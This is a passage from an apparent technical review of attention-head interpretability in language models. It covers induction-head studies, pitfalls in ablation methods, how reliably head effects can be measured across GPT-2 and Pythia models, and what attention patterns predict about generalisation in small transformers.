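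In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained language models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, with or without short repeated sequences mixed in to strengthen the induction attention pattern. The repetitions increased induction-head activity but didn't consistently improve performance on tasks with a few worked examples. Removing the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer reduced performance more than removing matched random heads, and the relative drop was largest in models trained only on ordinary text. A stronger induction score therefore didn't mean that a model depended more on its induction heads.

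Technical errors can also invalidate an ablation. A common shortcut zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads. Huang found that its results were almost uncorrelated with those of correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods' top-five lists had no heads in common. Huang used log-probabilities because accuracy can hide effects. GPT-2 small copied correctly 99.5% of the time, so removing a head could make it much less confident without changing any answers.

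### How repeatable is a head's effect?

A head's effect on output is often much noisier than its internal measurements. Basavaraj and Kumar split their texts into two halves, measured every head on each half, and correlated the two rankings. To measure a head's effect, they removed only the part of its output that points along the current token's own value vector, a smaller edit than removing the whole head. Their internal statistic was the cosine similarity described earlier, so their correlations don't show how reliable attention weights are.

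| Model | Documents per half | Reliability of effect | Reliability of cosine | Correlation between cosine and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 0.80 | 0.997 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.42 | 0.994 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-410M | 64 | 0.53 | 0.991 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.003 |

With a reliability of 0.42, even a perfect predictor of the true effects would correlate at only about 0.77 with the average of the two halves. Noise therefore weakens the observed correlation in Pythia-160M but can't account for a value as low as 0.15. In Pythia-2.8B the effects are fairly repeatable, yet the cosine still hardly predicts them.

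The standard formula for combining repeated measurements suggests that Pythia-160M would need roughly 350 documents per half to reach a reliability of 0.8. The number depends on the edit and the texts. For example, Huang's whole-head ablations on a single sentence template reached a reliability of 0.974 in GPT-2 small with 100 examples per half.

A ranking of heads can be unreliable overall but still identify the strongest ones. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared a fast approximation of each head's effect with a direct measurement in Llama-3.1-70B. The rank correlation was only 0.60, but the two top-20 lists overlapped by 95%. The disagreement was mostly among heads with small effects, where small errors can easily change the order.

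### What attention patterns are still good for

An attention weight accurately describes where a head reads, and one run of the model gives the weights of every head. Testing each head's effect takes at least one extra run per head, so attention scores are a quick way to choose which heads to test. The threshold should be lenient, because heads that matter may not have the highest scores. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which researchers identify by their effect on the output, and found that the function vector heads drive in-context learning. The two groups had little overlap, but the function vector heads had relatively high induction scores, so a top-ten list could miss heads that a longer list would include.

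Attention patterns can also predict behaviour that ablation doesn't explain. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to be properly nested. Some models had heads whose attention separated the positions that broke the nesting rule from those that didn't. These models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings where the two rules gave different answers.

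Li and colleagues then used the uniform baseline as an intervention by forcing every head to attend uniformly. Models with heads that attended to the violations got worse at applying the nesting rule, while models with heads that attended to the correctly nested positions in these strings got better. The second attention pattern predicted the rule even though it interfered with it.

The same intervention reduced accuracy on strings like those in training by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, because other parts of the model may compensate on familiar inputs. But their predictions relied on comparing hundreds of models with at most three layers, which a researcher studying a single large model can't do.
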